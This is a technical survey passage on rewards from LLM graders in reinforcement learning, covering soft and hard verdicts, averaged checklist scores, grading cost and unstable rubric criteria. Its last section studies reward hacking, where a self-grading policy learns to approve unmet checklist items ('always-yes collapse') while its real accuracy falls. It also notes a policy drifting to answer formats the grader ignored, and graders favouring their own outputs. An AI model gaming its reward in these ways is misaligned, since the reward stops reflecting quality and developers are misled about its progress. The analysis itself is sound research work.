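Training on hard verdicts achieved 82% of the full method's improvement on HealthBench and nearly all of it on LLMEval-Med. The 3.1-point difference on HealthBench is larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same policy, which had a standard deviation of about 1.1, but these repeats do not measure variation between training runs. The soft version's responses were slightly shorter, so length does not explain its lead. A policy trained with a stronger outside grader and HealthBench's official rubrics scored 56.1, 6.3 points above the full method.

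Switching to hard verdicts also changes more than the reward, because *SERPO* uses the same verdicts to select the archived responses, weight the criteria, decide which criteria to drop and rescale the scores. The 3.1-point gain from soft verdicts therefore comes from their effect on the whole system, and part of it may be due to better rubrics.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to ties, which arise because hard verdicts treat borderline responses alike. They do not report how many ties there were or how often the soft verdicts broke them correctly.

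### How often a broken tie is right

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, did count ties. Their method computes an expected score on a 20-point scale for each criterion and averages it over criteria and repeated gradings. The scale uses letters instead of numbers to avoid two-digit ratings that span several tokens. The grader analyzes two attempts at a task together, then rates each one.

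When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded coding agents on command-line tasks, the most likely rating tied in 26.7% of pairs. Averaging 16 gradings reduced ties to 5.5%. The expected score never tied, even with one grading.

In one example of a tie, the task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The first attempt compared the new query's results with the original's and was correct. The second made the comparison on an altered copy of the database and failed the hidden test. Gemini graded the pair 100 times.

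| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The most likely rating usually tied the two attempts, but it never ranked the failed one higher. The expected score on the same scale ranked the failed attempt higher in 31 gradings. In GRPO, a tie would give both attempts the same advantage, whereas each of those 31 gradings would favor the failed attempt. The ranking by expected score varies because Gemini writes a new analysis each time. Most gradings rank this pair correctly, so averaging the expected scores from several gradings would help.

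Another experiment gives less reason to break ties. GPT-5.5 does not provide token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed its written reasoning to Gemini and computed the expected score from Gemini's ratings. The next table compares these expected scores with GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings, using one grading per pair.

| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's rating | 74.9% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
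| Expected score from Gemini | 80.1% | 0% | 19.9% |

The paper counts a tie as an error and therefore reports a gain of 5.2 points. But the share of wrong rankings also rose, by 5.7 points. If ties count as half right, GPT-5.5's own ratings score 80.4%, slightly better than the expected score. The result is similar when both methods average 16 gradings. The two scores come from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the expected score. On RewardBench, by contrast, the expected score broke about 70% of ties correctly. The value of breaking ties seems to depend on the grader and on how hard the pairs are.

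Kwok and colleagues also used their scores in training. On competition mathematics, adding the score to a reward for correct answers let GRPO reach the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The baseline used no grader scores, so this shows that the grader's judgment was useful but doesn't show that the scores had to be soft.

### Four forms of one judgment

A developer can turn the grader's probability p into a reward by using p itself, its logarithm, or its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). For a yes-or-no grader, the logit is the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". A small pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared all three with a hard verdict.

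The grader in this pilot, DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimates the probability that it wrote a response, rather than judging the response's quality. The policy, a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, gets a higher reward when the grader attributes the policy's responses to itself. This improves accuracy because the grader attributes correct responses to itself more often. In the main experiments, among questions where the policy gave both correct and incorrect responses, the correct ones had the higher average reward for 83% of questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 78% on KodCode, a set of programming tasks.

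Each pilot run lasted 374 updates, with groups of four responses. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on about 300 questions per dataset.

| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Logit | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Hard verdict (p above 0.5) | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The average gains have standard errors of 1.8 to 2.0 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points. The log-probability's 6.0-point lead over the hard verdict is probably not due to the choice of questions. The plain probability's 1.7-point lead could easily be due to that choice, and the hard verdict did better on KodCode.

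These errors also don't include variation between training runs, because the pilot used only one random seed. In the main experiments, which used the log-probability and three seeds, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on KodCode. The pilot was a reasonable way to choose a reward for those experiments, but it is weak evidence for a general ranking of rewards.

The main experiments also suggest that an accurate hard verdict can make up for many ties. One of the comparison rewards was a program's hard verdict on whether the answer was correct. It left all four responses tied in 74% to 93% of groups, compared with at most 1.1% for the log-probability. Training on the hard verdict still led to higher accuracy than training on the log-probability on GSM8K (71.9% against 68.8%) and KodCode (47.0% against 44.3%), and accuracy was only about a point lower on the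 other two datasets.

### How each form spaces the rewards

The three soft forms always rank responses in the same order, so the choice among them can affect GRPO only through the gaps between rewards. A small increase in p raises the log-probability by that increase divided by p, and the logit by the increase divided by p(1 − p). The logarithm therefore enlarges differences near 0, while the logit enlarges them near both 0 and 1. The next table gives the GRPO advantages for a group of weak responses and a group of strong ones.

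| Group | p | Advantage from p | From log p | From the logit | From the hard verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001 | −0.88 | −1.52 | −1.51 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.01 | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.03 | −0.14 | +0.49 | +0.47 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.10 | +1.67 | +1.20 | +1.21 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.90 | −1.67 | −1.67 | −1.21 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.97 | +0.14 | +0.15 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.99 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.17 | 0 |
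| Strong | 0.999 | +0.88 | +0.87 | +1.51 | 0 |

In the weak group, the plain probability mainly rewards the single best response, while the logarithm and the logit mainly penalize the worst. In the strong group, the logarithm behaves almost exactly like the plain probability and penalizes the worst response, while the logit mainly rewards the best. *RLBFF* (2025), which uses the logit as its reward with GRPO, also reports that in weak groups most responses get a positive update and the few worst get a negative one. It adds that replacing the plain probability with the logit does not change the ideal policy, since the response with the highest p always has the highest logit.

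Spacing matters even more if the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation. *SHIFT* (2026) trains video models on a classifier's output and only subtracts the group mean. When the classifier's probabilities crowded near 0 or 1, the advantages shrank almost to nothing and training stalled. The logits kept the responses apart, but they have no upper or lower limit, so the method clips the advantages to keep training stable.

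Whether this saturation is a fault depends on the grader's calibration. If responses with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are correct 99% and 99.9% of the time, the difference between them is tiny and should have little effect, but the logit treats it as slightly larger than the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. If the grader is overconfident but its logits still rank responses well, the logit recovers useful differences that the probability hides. A soft reward equals the average of sampled hard verdicts only when it is the plain probability, not its logarithm or logit.

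The case for the logarithm is clearest when the probabilities are extremely small. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for the probability that it would produce a reference answer after its own reasoning. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0000000002. On long answers, the policy learned nothing from rewards based on that probability, while log-probabilities worked about as well as ordinary training on the reference answers. On short mathematics answers, both kinds of reward worked. A grader's verdict is a single token, so its probability is rarely that small, and this result is only weak evidence about rubric grading.

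When the developer has only repeated votes, the logarithm needs a correction, because a response with no "yes" votes would otherwise get a reward of minus infinity. When GPT-5 Mini replaced DeepSeek as the grader, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* took ten votes per response and used log((m + 1) / 12), where m is the number of "yes" votes. With this formula, going from zero "yes" votes to one raises the reward by 0.69, while going from nine to ten raises it by only 0.10. In single runs, accuracy rose on three of the four datasets. It fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K because the policy began to write its final answers in a format that the scoring program did not accept but the grader had no reason to penalize.

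None of these tests of the logarithm and logit used a rubric, where the choice also changes how criteria combine. Suppose response A has probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01 on four equally weighted criteria, and response B has 0.6 on all of them. Averaging the probabilities favors A, 0.72 to 0.60, but averaging their logarithms favors B, −0.51 to −1.19, because one near-certain failure outweighs three near-certain passes. That may be right for a safety requirement, but on an optional criterion it gives a single confident grader mistake far more influence than the criterion's weight suggests.

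## Averaging 25 sampled scores for each checklist item

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) describes Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), in which the grader scores each checklist item 25 times and the code takes the mean. These means determine, before training, which of two responses the policy should learn to prefer. The policy never receives them as a reward during training.

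### From an instruction to a preference pair

Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from WildChat. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answered each one, with varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways a response could fail, phrased them as yes-or-no questions, and gave each an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the instruction to make a sentence with "dense", the checklist asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Every checklist also has a fixed item, with weight 100, that requires a direct answer in a suitable tone. The researchers added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response.

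The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. The 72B model then grades one response on one item at a time and returns only a number from 0 to 100. Its prompt describes 100 as an optimal response, 75 as a good one with room for minor improvements, and 50 as adequate with notable flaws. The mean of the 25 scores therefore reflects both how well the response meets the item and how sure the grader is. For example, the mean is 85 whether the grader gives ten scores of 100 and fifteen of 75 or gives 85 every time.

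Because the grader answers immediately, the mean of 25 scores estimates the expected score that G-Eval uses. Sampling at temperature 1.3 slightly distorts this estimate by making unlikely scores come up more often. With an open model, a developer could compute the expected score directly from its token probabilities. Qwen splits numbers into single-digit tokens, so the code would also need the probabilities of the second digit after each likely first digit.

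Language models are poor at checks such as counting letters. If a program can verify an item exactly, the 72B model writes that program, and the code averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the grader's mean. This halves the effect of a mistake by either. In one example, a Spanish translation of a greeting, a program gave 100 to a garbled mixture of languages, while the grader gave it 0 on both checklist items. Leaving out the fixed item, the garbled text gets a total of 25 instead of 0, still far below the correct translation.

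The code averages the item scores, weighted by importance. It keeps the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one item, and labels the response with the higher weighted average "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy to make the chosen response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

DPO uses only the order of the two responses. A pair with totals of 90 and 30 counts as much as one with 62 and 60, so the soft scores become a hard label, unlike the soft labels in Constitutional AI. Sampling noise matters only if it reverses the order or changes which pairs are kept. The filter can still keep pairs with close totals. For example, if response A scores 90 and 30 on two equally weighted items and response B scores 38 and 80, the pair passes because of the 52-point difference on the first item, but the totals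 are 60 and 59. If single scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, A ranks first 69% of the time with 25 scores per item and 57% with three.

### What the 25 scores contributed

The table compares RLCF with training on 25 scores for the whole response. Both methods use the same grader and nearly identical prompts. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions. The other two measure win rates against GPT-4 models.

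| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| 25 scores for the whole response | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 25 scores for each checklist item | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Both trained policies used averaged scores, but only the one with checklists improved, so the gain comes from the checklist. Checklist quality also mattered. The FollowBench score was 72.8 when the 72B model wrote the checklist from the instruction without seeing any responses.

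Viswanathan and colleagues then varied the number of scores per item. Grading took 32 hours with 3 scores, 40 with 5, 72 with 10 and 92 with 25, on one node of eight H100 GPUs. Training the policy on the resulting pairs took about 3 hours. All four settings gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, and performance dropped significantly on constraints about content and situation. The researchers suggest that noisy scores are usually good enough, but that more stable scores help with difficult, ambiguous constraints.

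This fits the calculation above, since ambiguous items should have the most variable scores. But the paper does not report how much the scores varied, and no run used a single score per item. The test shows that averaging 5 scores keeps most of the benefit of averaging 25, but not how much averaging a few scores improves on using one.

### The number of grader calls

If the grader judges each criterion separately, the number of calls per prompt is

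calls = responses × criteria × samples

Grading eight responses to a prompt on 7.5 criteria each, the average in *Rubrics as Rewards*, takes 60 calls with one verdict per criterion and 1,500 with 25 samples. With 128 prompts per update, the total rises from 7,680 calls to 192,000. RLCF needs only two responses per instruction and grades them once, before training, while an online method has to grade new responses at every update. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), grader calls took up most of the running time even with one call per response.

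The cost rises more slowly than the number of samples if the grader processes the prompt once and generates several answers from it. The next table shows the cost of 1,000 verdicts with a 1,000-token prompt, using the GPT-5.4 prices from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026): $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Grader's answer | One sample | 25 samples, separate calls | 25 samples, one call |
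|---|---|---|---|
| A number (3 tokens) | $2.55 | $63.63 | $3.63 |
| An explanation and a number (200 tokens) | $5.50 | $137.50 | $77.50 |

Drawing 25 samples from one call costs 42% more than drawing one if the grader returns only a number, but 14 times as much if the grader also writes an explanation, because it must write 25 of them. RLCF also sampled all its scores from one prompt, which helps explain why its grading time rose less than threefold when the number of scores rose more than eightfold.

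### Caching, batching and early stopping

Prompt caching makes it cheaper to judge several criteria separately. The provider stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and charges less for those tokens when another prompt begins the same way, in this case $0.25 per million instead of $2.50. The instruction and the response therefore have to come before the criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), caching lowered the cost of one grader's separate verdicts from $3.45 to $1.84, even though it covered only an opening that was the same in every prompt.

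Batching puts all the criteria for a response into one call, which reduces the 60 calls to eight. The cost falls less sharply, because the grader still writes a verdict for every criterion. For the same grader, separate verdicts took 4.9 times as many requests as whole-rubric grading but cost only 1.8 times as much. Batching saves more when the text is long compared with the verdicts. *MatrixReward* (2026), which compares responses in pairs, cut its calls per group from 112 to 28 by requesting all the rubric decisions on a pair at once. It used 74% fewer tokens, and the trained policy's average benchmark score fell only from 63.0 to 62.2.

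Batching can also make errors on different criteria more correlated, so they are less likely to cancel when the code adds up the criteria. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the correlation between a grader's scores for different qualities of an essay after accounting for the essay's overall quality. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16.

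Early stopping saves the most verdicts on clear cases. Suppose the code draws two verdicts, stops if they agree, and otherwise continues to 25. A criterion with a 0.99 probability of "yes" then needs 2.5 verdicts on average, 90% fewer than 25. One with a probability of 0.6 needs 13. But even for this criterion, the first two verdicts agree 52% of the time, and the code then records a 1 or a 0. The average recorded score is 0.64 instead of 0.60, so stopping early adds a small bias as well as more noise.

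### How much current graders vary

Whether any of this is worthwhile depends on how often the grader changes its verdict. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had three current models grade 100 fixed responses four times each. The responses answered finance and law questions from PRBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics. The first two columns of figures show their measurements. The last two use the earlier formula for the chance that an advantage has the correct sign, assuming groups of eight whose noise-free rewards have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

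| Grader | Average standard deviation of the total score | Same total in all four gradings | Correct sign, one grading | Correct sign, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.45 points | 76% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.06 points | 62% | 96% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.42 points | 40% | 84% | 99% |

At this spread, averaging helps DeepSeek considerably and GPT-6 Astra hardly at all. If the noise-free rewards differed by only 2 points, a single grading would give the correct sign 93% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, 76% with Claude and 65% with DeepSeek. These figures are rough because the formula assumes equal noise for every response, and many of the responses here had none.

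A total score can change often even when single verdicts rarely do. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry exams four times on 28 pass-or-fail criteria. Only 49% of students got the same total all four times. If the criteria vary independently, the four verdicts on a criterion agreed about 97.5% of the time. Most of the changes in total were small, since 94.7% of students got the same overall pass or fail in all four gradings.

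The near-perfect repeatability in the earlier studies does not extend to every rubric. The grader in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* agreed with itself at a rate of 0.983, but its criteria described specific steps in mathematical solutions, such as expanding a product correctly. When Yin and colleagues trained on HealthBench with a different open grader, gpt-oss-120b, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable. They counted a criterion as unstable if, roughly, more than a quarter of the responses got split votes over five gradings. The difference may arise because medical criteria often require broader judgments.

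### Dropping unstable criteria

Averaging five votes leaves a lot of noise on such criteria. If 16 responses all have a 0.6 probability of passing a criterion on each vote, their vote fractions will still have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and GRPO will treat these chance differences as differences in quality.

*RAR²* addresses this by removing the criterion. The grader judges each of 16 responses five times on every criterion. The code then estimates how much of the variation in the vote fractions comes from stable differences between responses:

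reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

K is the number of verdicts per response, and φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. If φ is 0.5, five verdicts have a reliability of 0.83. If φ is 0.1, their reliability is only 0.36, so nearly two thirds of the variation is noise. Sixteen responses are too few to measure φ precisely, so the code computes a probability distribution for it. It drops the criterion for the whole group unless the reliability has at least a 55% probability of being 0.5 or more. It always keeps criteria with very large weights, so that noise cannot remove an essential requirement.

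The comparison method also averaged five verdicts but kept every criterion. Dropping unreliable criteria raised the average score across five test sets from 30.6 to 33.7 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a 30-billion-parameter policy. These results are averages of three runs. The next table gives the smaller policy's HealthBench scores with different rules for dropping criteria.

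| Rule | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Keep all criteria | 46.2 |
| Drop criteria at random, at the same rate as the 55% rule | 43.1 |
| Require a 40% probability (drops 1.6% of criteria) | 46.7 |
| Require a 55% probability | 49.7 |
| Require a 70% probability (drops 25.8%) | 44.6 |

The method depends on choosing both the right criteria and a good threshold, and a developer with a different grader would have to find the threshold again. Going from five to seven verdicts required 40% more calls but changed the scores by at most 0.54 points, and lowered them in three of four settings.

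Yin and colleagues also report that agreement between the training signal and human experts on PRBench rose from 72% to 96% with gpt-oss-120b. Dropping criteria cannot explain the whole increase. The original verdicts were wrong on 27.8% of items and the method dropped 15.1%, so at least 12.7% should still have been wrong, but the paper reports 1.8%. The two methods' percentages are hard to compare because the experts used different labels for each, with "drop" as an extra option for *RAR²*. In a blind comparison of finished responses, which is better evidence, experts preferred the *RAR²* policy's response in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the other policy's in 9, with 19 ties.

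Lowering the grader's temperature makes its verdicts more stable and takes less compute than averaging 25 samples. *Rubric-Grounded RL* ran its grader at 0.1 for this reason. But when Yin and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b always choose the most probable token, its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with random sampling and high reasoning effort.

### Eight scores on RewardBench 2

The largest reported gain from averaging comes from a test that used overall ratings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation and rated each response from 1 to 10. The correct response got the highest score 71.7% of the time with one rating per response, and 81.5% of the time with the mean of eight.

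The benchmark counts every tie as an error, and ties (possibly only those for first place) fell from 20.4% to 4.5%.

| Outcome | One rating | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response alone in first place | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie for first place | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong response alone in first place | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Averaging reduced ties by 15.9 points, of which 9.8 became correct choices and 6.1 became wrong ones. If a tie counted as half right, the gain would shrink from 9.8 points to about 1.9. That may understate the benefit of averaging, because some ties involve three responses or leave out the correct one. Still, most of the gain came from turning whole-number ratings into finer ones, as with the expected score on the original RewardBench. The ratings were already fairly steady, with an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

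Two ratings per response gave 77.3% accuracy and three gave 78.4%, about two thirds of the full gain. Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt once. The money was better spent on a cheaper grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 84.8% with eight ratings at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for the type of task raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with eight ratings by another 2.1 points.

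Averaging raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, because the service did not return identical answers to identical requests. To save money, one variant took extra samples only when a smaller model's ratings varied, but it did poorly, with 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Variation between ratings was only a weak sign that the grader was wrong.

### Why high self-agreement limits the gain

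Averaging adds little information when a grader's pass-or-fail verdict rarely changes between samples. If a grader returns "yes" with probability 0.99, all 25 verdicts will be "yes" 78% of the time, and the soft verdict will then be identical to a hard one. Two responses that tie on a single verdict will therefore usually still tie after averaging.

Averaging is similarly limited in how many mistakes it can correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* also compared its grader with two human annotators on 664 criteria, and the grader's verdict differed from theirs on 10.7%. Repeated gradings differed on only 1.7%. At most 1.7% of verdicts can therefore go against the grader's own majority, so even a majority vote over unlimited samples would still disagree with the humans on at least about 9.0%. The repeat test covered only ten solutions, so the exact limit is uncertain, but a developer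 can estimate it for any rubric by having the grader judge a few hundred criteria twice.

With ratings there is more noise to remove, but other errors can still be larger. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The differences in the scores had these sources:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their prompts | 60.2% |
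| Some graders being stricter than others | 16.7% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular essays or prompts | 15.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same grader | 7.8% |

GRPO cancels a grader's general strictness because the same grader scores the whole group. It does not cancel the error specific to that grader and a particular essay, which has a standard deviation of about 59 points. Repeated scores of the same essay also vary, with a standard deviation of 43 points, which brings the combined standard deviation to 73. Averaging five scores lowers it to 62, and no number of repetitions can lower it below 59. Errors shared by all 12 models would add to this, because this analysis counts them as differences between essays.

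Repeating the same prompt also hides errors that depend on its wording. In tests by Yagubyan, switching to an equivalent prompt reversed the majority choice in 25% of cases. Spreading the same number of samples over several wordings would average out part of this error and take little extra compute. Using different graders could also average out some of their biases.

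## Repeated votes and the collapse of a self-grading model

The biases that extra votes cannot remove are hardest to control when the policy grades itself. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested two methods at the AI company Cohere. Soft-RLVR trains a policy on checklist verdicts from a separate grader. In Soft-SVeRL, the policy grades its own responses, using the same weights that training is changing.

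### What "soft" means here

In both methods, "soft" describes the reward for the whole response, which is the share of checklist items it passes. Each item still gets a hard verdict. The grader votes yes or no on an item m times, and the item passes if the vote fraction reaches a threshold τ. With k items,

vote fraction = yes votes / m

item verdict = 1 if the vote fraction is at least τ, otherwise 0

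s = items passed / k

Soft-SVeRL then gives a bonus for passing everything:

reward = 1 if s = 1, otherwise β × s

Suppose the prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and the response contains the word "travelers". The table shows made-up votes on this response, with τ = 0.75.

| Checklist item | Yes votes | Vote fraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | 1 |
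| Every bullet point is about Paris | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 1 |
| The word "travel" does not appear | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0 |

The response passes two of three items, so s is 0.67. Dash and colleagues do not give a value for β, but if it is 0.5, the reward is 0.33. One more yes vote on the last item would triple the reward to 1, whereas the average of the three vote fractions would only rise from 0.79 to 0.83. The value of β matters only in groups where some response passes every item. In other groups, β scales all the rewards equally, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it.

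### A checklist compared with one overall judgment

The alternative to a checklist is to ask the grader once whether the response follows the whole prompt. Two rates describe the accuracy of either method. The true-positive rate, TP, is the share of correct responses (or met items) that the grader passes. The true-negative rate, TN, is the share of faulty responses (or unmet items) that it fails. The average verdict is then

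(1 − TN) + b × truth, with b = TP + TN − 1

This is the earlier formula for a grader with fixed error rates, and b again scales the differences between responses. For a single pass-or-fail reward, *Rate or Fate?* shows that the average advantage GRPO gives correct responses is b/σ higher than the average it gives faulty ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts.

Dash and colleagues measured the rates of two open OpenAI models on responses from the untrained policy, using a program's exact checks as ground truth.

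| Grader | TP, overall | TP, items | TN, overall | TN, items | b, overall | b, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.139 | 0.590 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.261 | 0.572 |

If half the responses are correct, the smaller model's overall judgment gives the correct ones an average advantage only 0.28 higher than the incorrect ones. With a perfect grader, the difference would be 2.

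The checklist has a cost of its own. If the goal is a response that meets every item, then partial credit rewards responses that fall short of it. Dash and colleagues prove when the benefit outweighs this cost. They compare the training update from each method with the update that the strict truth would produce. For a given response, both updates multiply a reward by the same direction, so the comparison comes down to the expected squared errors of the two rewards. Let Δ be the share of items that a faulty response meets, and let TP′, TN′ and b′ be the rates for single items. The checklist is guaranteed to be at least as close to the ideal in two cases:

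- The response is correct, and TP′ ≥ TP.
- The response is faulty, and (1 − TN′ + b′Δ)² + 1/(4k) ≤ 1 − TN.

In the second condition, the term being squared is the bias, which is the average reward that a faulty response gets although it deserves 0. The term 1/(4k) is the largest variance that an average of k independent verdicts can have, so noise falls as the checklist grows. The right-hand side is the squared error of one overall verdict. The next table gives the errors for a four-item checklist, calculated from GPT-OSS-20B's measured rates.

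| Items met | Average checklist reward | Squared error, checklist | Squared error, overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The checklist does far better on correct responses but worse on near misses. A longer checklist would not fix its performance on near misses, because at these rates a faulty response that meets more than about half the items violates the condition even without noise.

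Dash and colleagues also report that a simpler condition, which compares only the biases, held for 81.5% of responses with either grader. For faulty responses, this condition requires b′Δ ≤ TN′ − TN. With the measured rates, Δ can be at most 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger, so in practice the response must meet no items. The remaining 18.5% are therefore partly correct responses, the kind that partial credit was introduced for.

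For GRPO, though, the theorem is too strict about checklists, because it counts a constant added to every reward as an error, and subtracting the group mean removes such constants. In the table, the average checklist reward is 0.15 lower for responses that meet three items than for those that meet four. The overall judgment separates correct from faulty responses by about the same amount, 0.14, but its verdicts have a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 for the checklist. The checklist therefore distinguishes a complete response from one that misses an item more reliably, even where the theorem offers no guarantee.

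The weakest assumption is that errors on different items are independent. As with Sunkavalli's essay scores, these errors can stay correlated even when the grader judges each item in a separate call. For example, a confident tone may lead the grader to pass several unmet items.

### Results with a separate grader

The policy in these experiments was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with extra training on math and code. It trained on 56,339 prompts with constraints such as length limits and required keywords. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. The constraints came from the same 25 types as IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that a program can score exactly. A run trained on that program's exact checks served as an upper reference.

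| Reward | IFEval after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, overall judgment | 80.80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, overall judgment | 85.58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 85.00% |
| Exact rules | 88.92% |

The checklist runs achieved about 70% of the improvement that exact rules gave. They used one vote per item, so none of this gain came from repeated voting. The checklist helped with the smaller grader but not with the larger one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts, and Dash and colleagues report only the best run from several learning rates, so a difference of 0.58 points means little.

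The 120B grader's overall judgment trained a good policy even though it agreed poorly with the program. Some of the disagreement reflects a difference in standards. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, a response might list *1984* and *Brave New World*. The program only counts the list items, while a language model may reject the books as political fiction. That defensible verdict is then treated as a mistake in the measured TP.

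A second set of runs, stopped after 200 steps, separated the quality of the checklist from that of the grader.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| True constraints from the dataset | 85.90% | 86.58% |

Training on exact rules reached 87.20% at this point. With the true constraints as the checklist, the graders' mistakes therefore lowered the score by only 1.3 and 0.6 points, so extra votes could recover little. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true constraints raised the score more, by 3.5 and 2.6 points.

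Dash and colleagues also used a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the grader, with DeepSeek-R1's checklists. The policy scored 73.83% on IFEval at the end of training, so it learned nothing useful from this grader. A self-grading version of this model starts with the same poor grader.

### How a self-grading model raises its own reward

Suppose a response meets two of three items, and the grader passes 90% of met items and 30% of unmet ones. The expected share of items passed is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70. If the policy learns to meet the third item, the share rises to 0.90. If the grader instead starts passing 90% of unmet items, the share also rises to 0.90, although the response is no better. Then b falls from 0.6 to 0, and the verdicts no longer carry any information about which items are met.

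The two routes correspond to two parts of the change in average reward:

change in reward = effect of writing different responses + effect of grading the same responses differently

The second part is zero when the grader is a separate model. When the grader shares weights with the model being trained, training can increase either part, and the reward alone does not show which has grown. Standard GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it leaves out the second part's direct contribution to the update, but every update still changes the weights that produce the next verdicts.

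Without safeguards, Soft-SVeRL's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues infer from these opposite trends that the grader was approving nearly every item on nearly every response, which they call "always-yes collapse." An always-yes grader has a TP of 1 and a TN of 0, so b is 0, and by the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* learning should stall, not go backward. The 19-point fall suggests that the grader favored worse responses for a time, or that training the shared weights to approve more also damaged the model's writing.

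Dash and colleagues also attribute the collapse to a model's likely overconfidence about the kinds of response that are easiest for it to write. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found signs of this before any training. They had 12 models grade responses on criteria that a program could check, and measured how often each model passed an unmet criterion. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 did this more often for their own responses than for those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On unit tests for code, the difference was significant for most models. A majority vote of five different models reduced the bias on IFEval but did not remove it.

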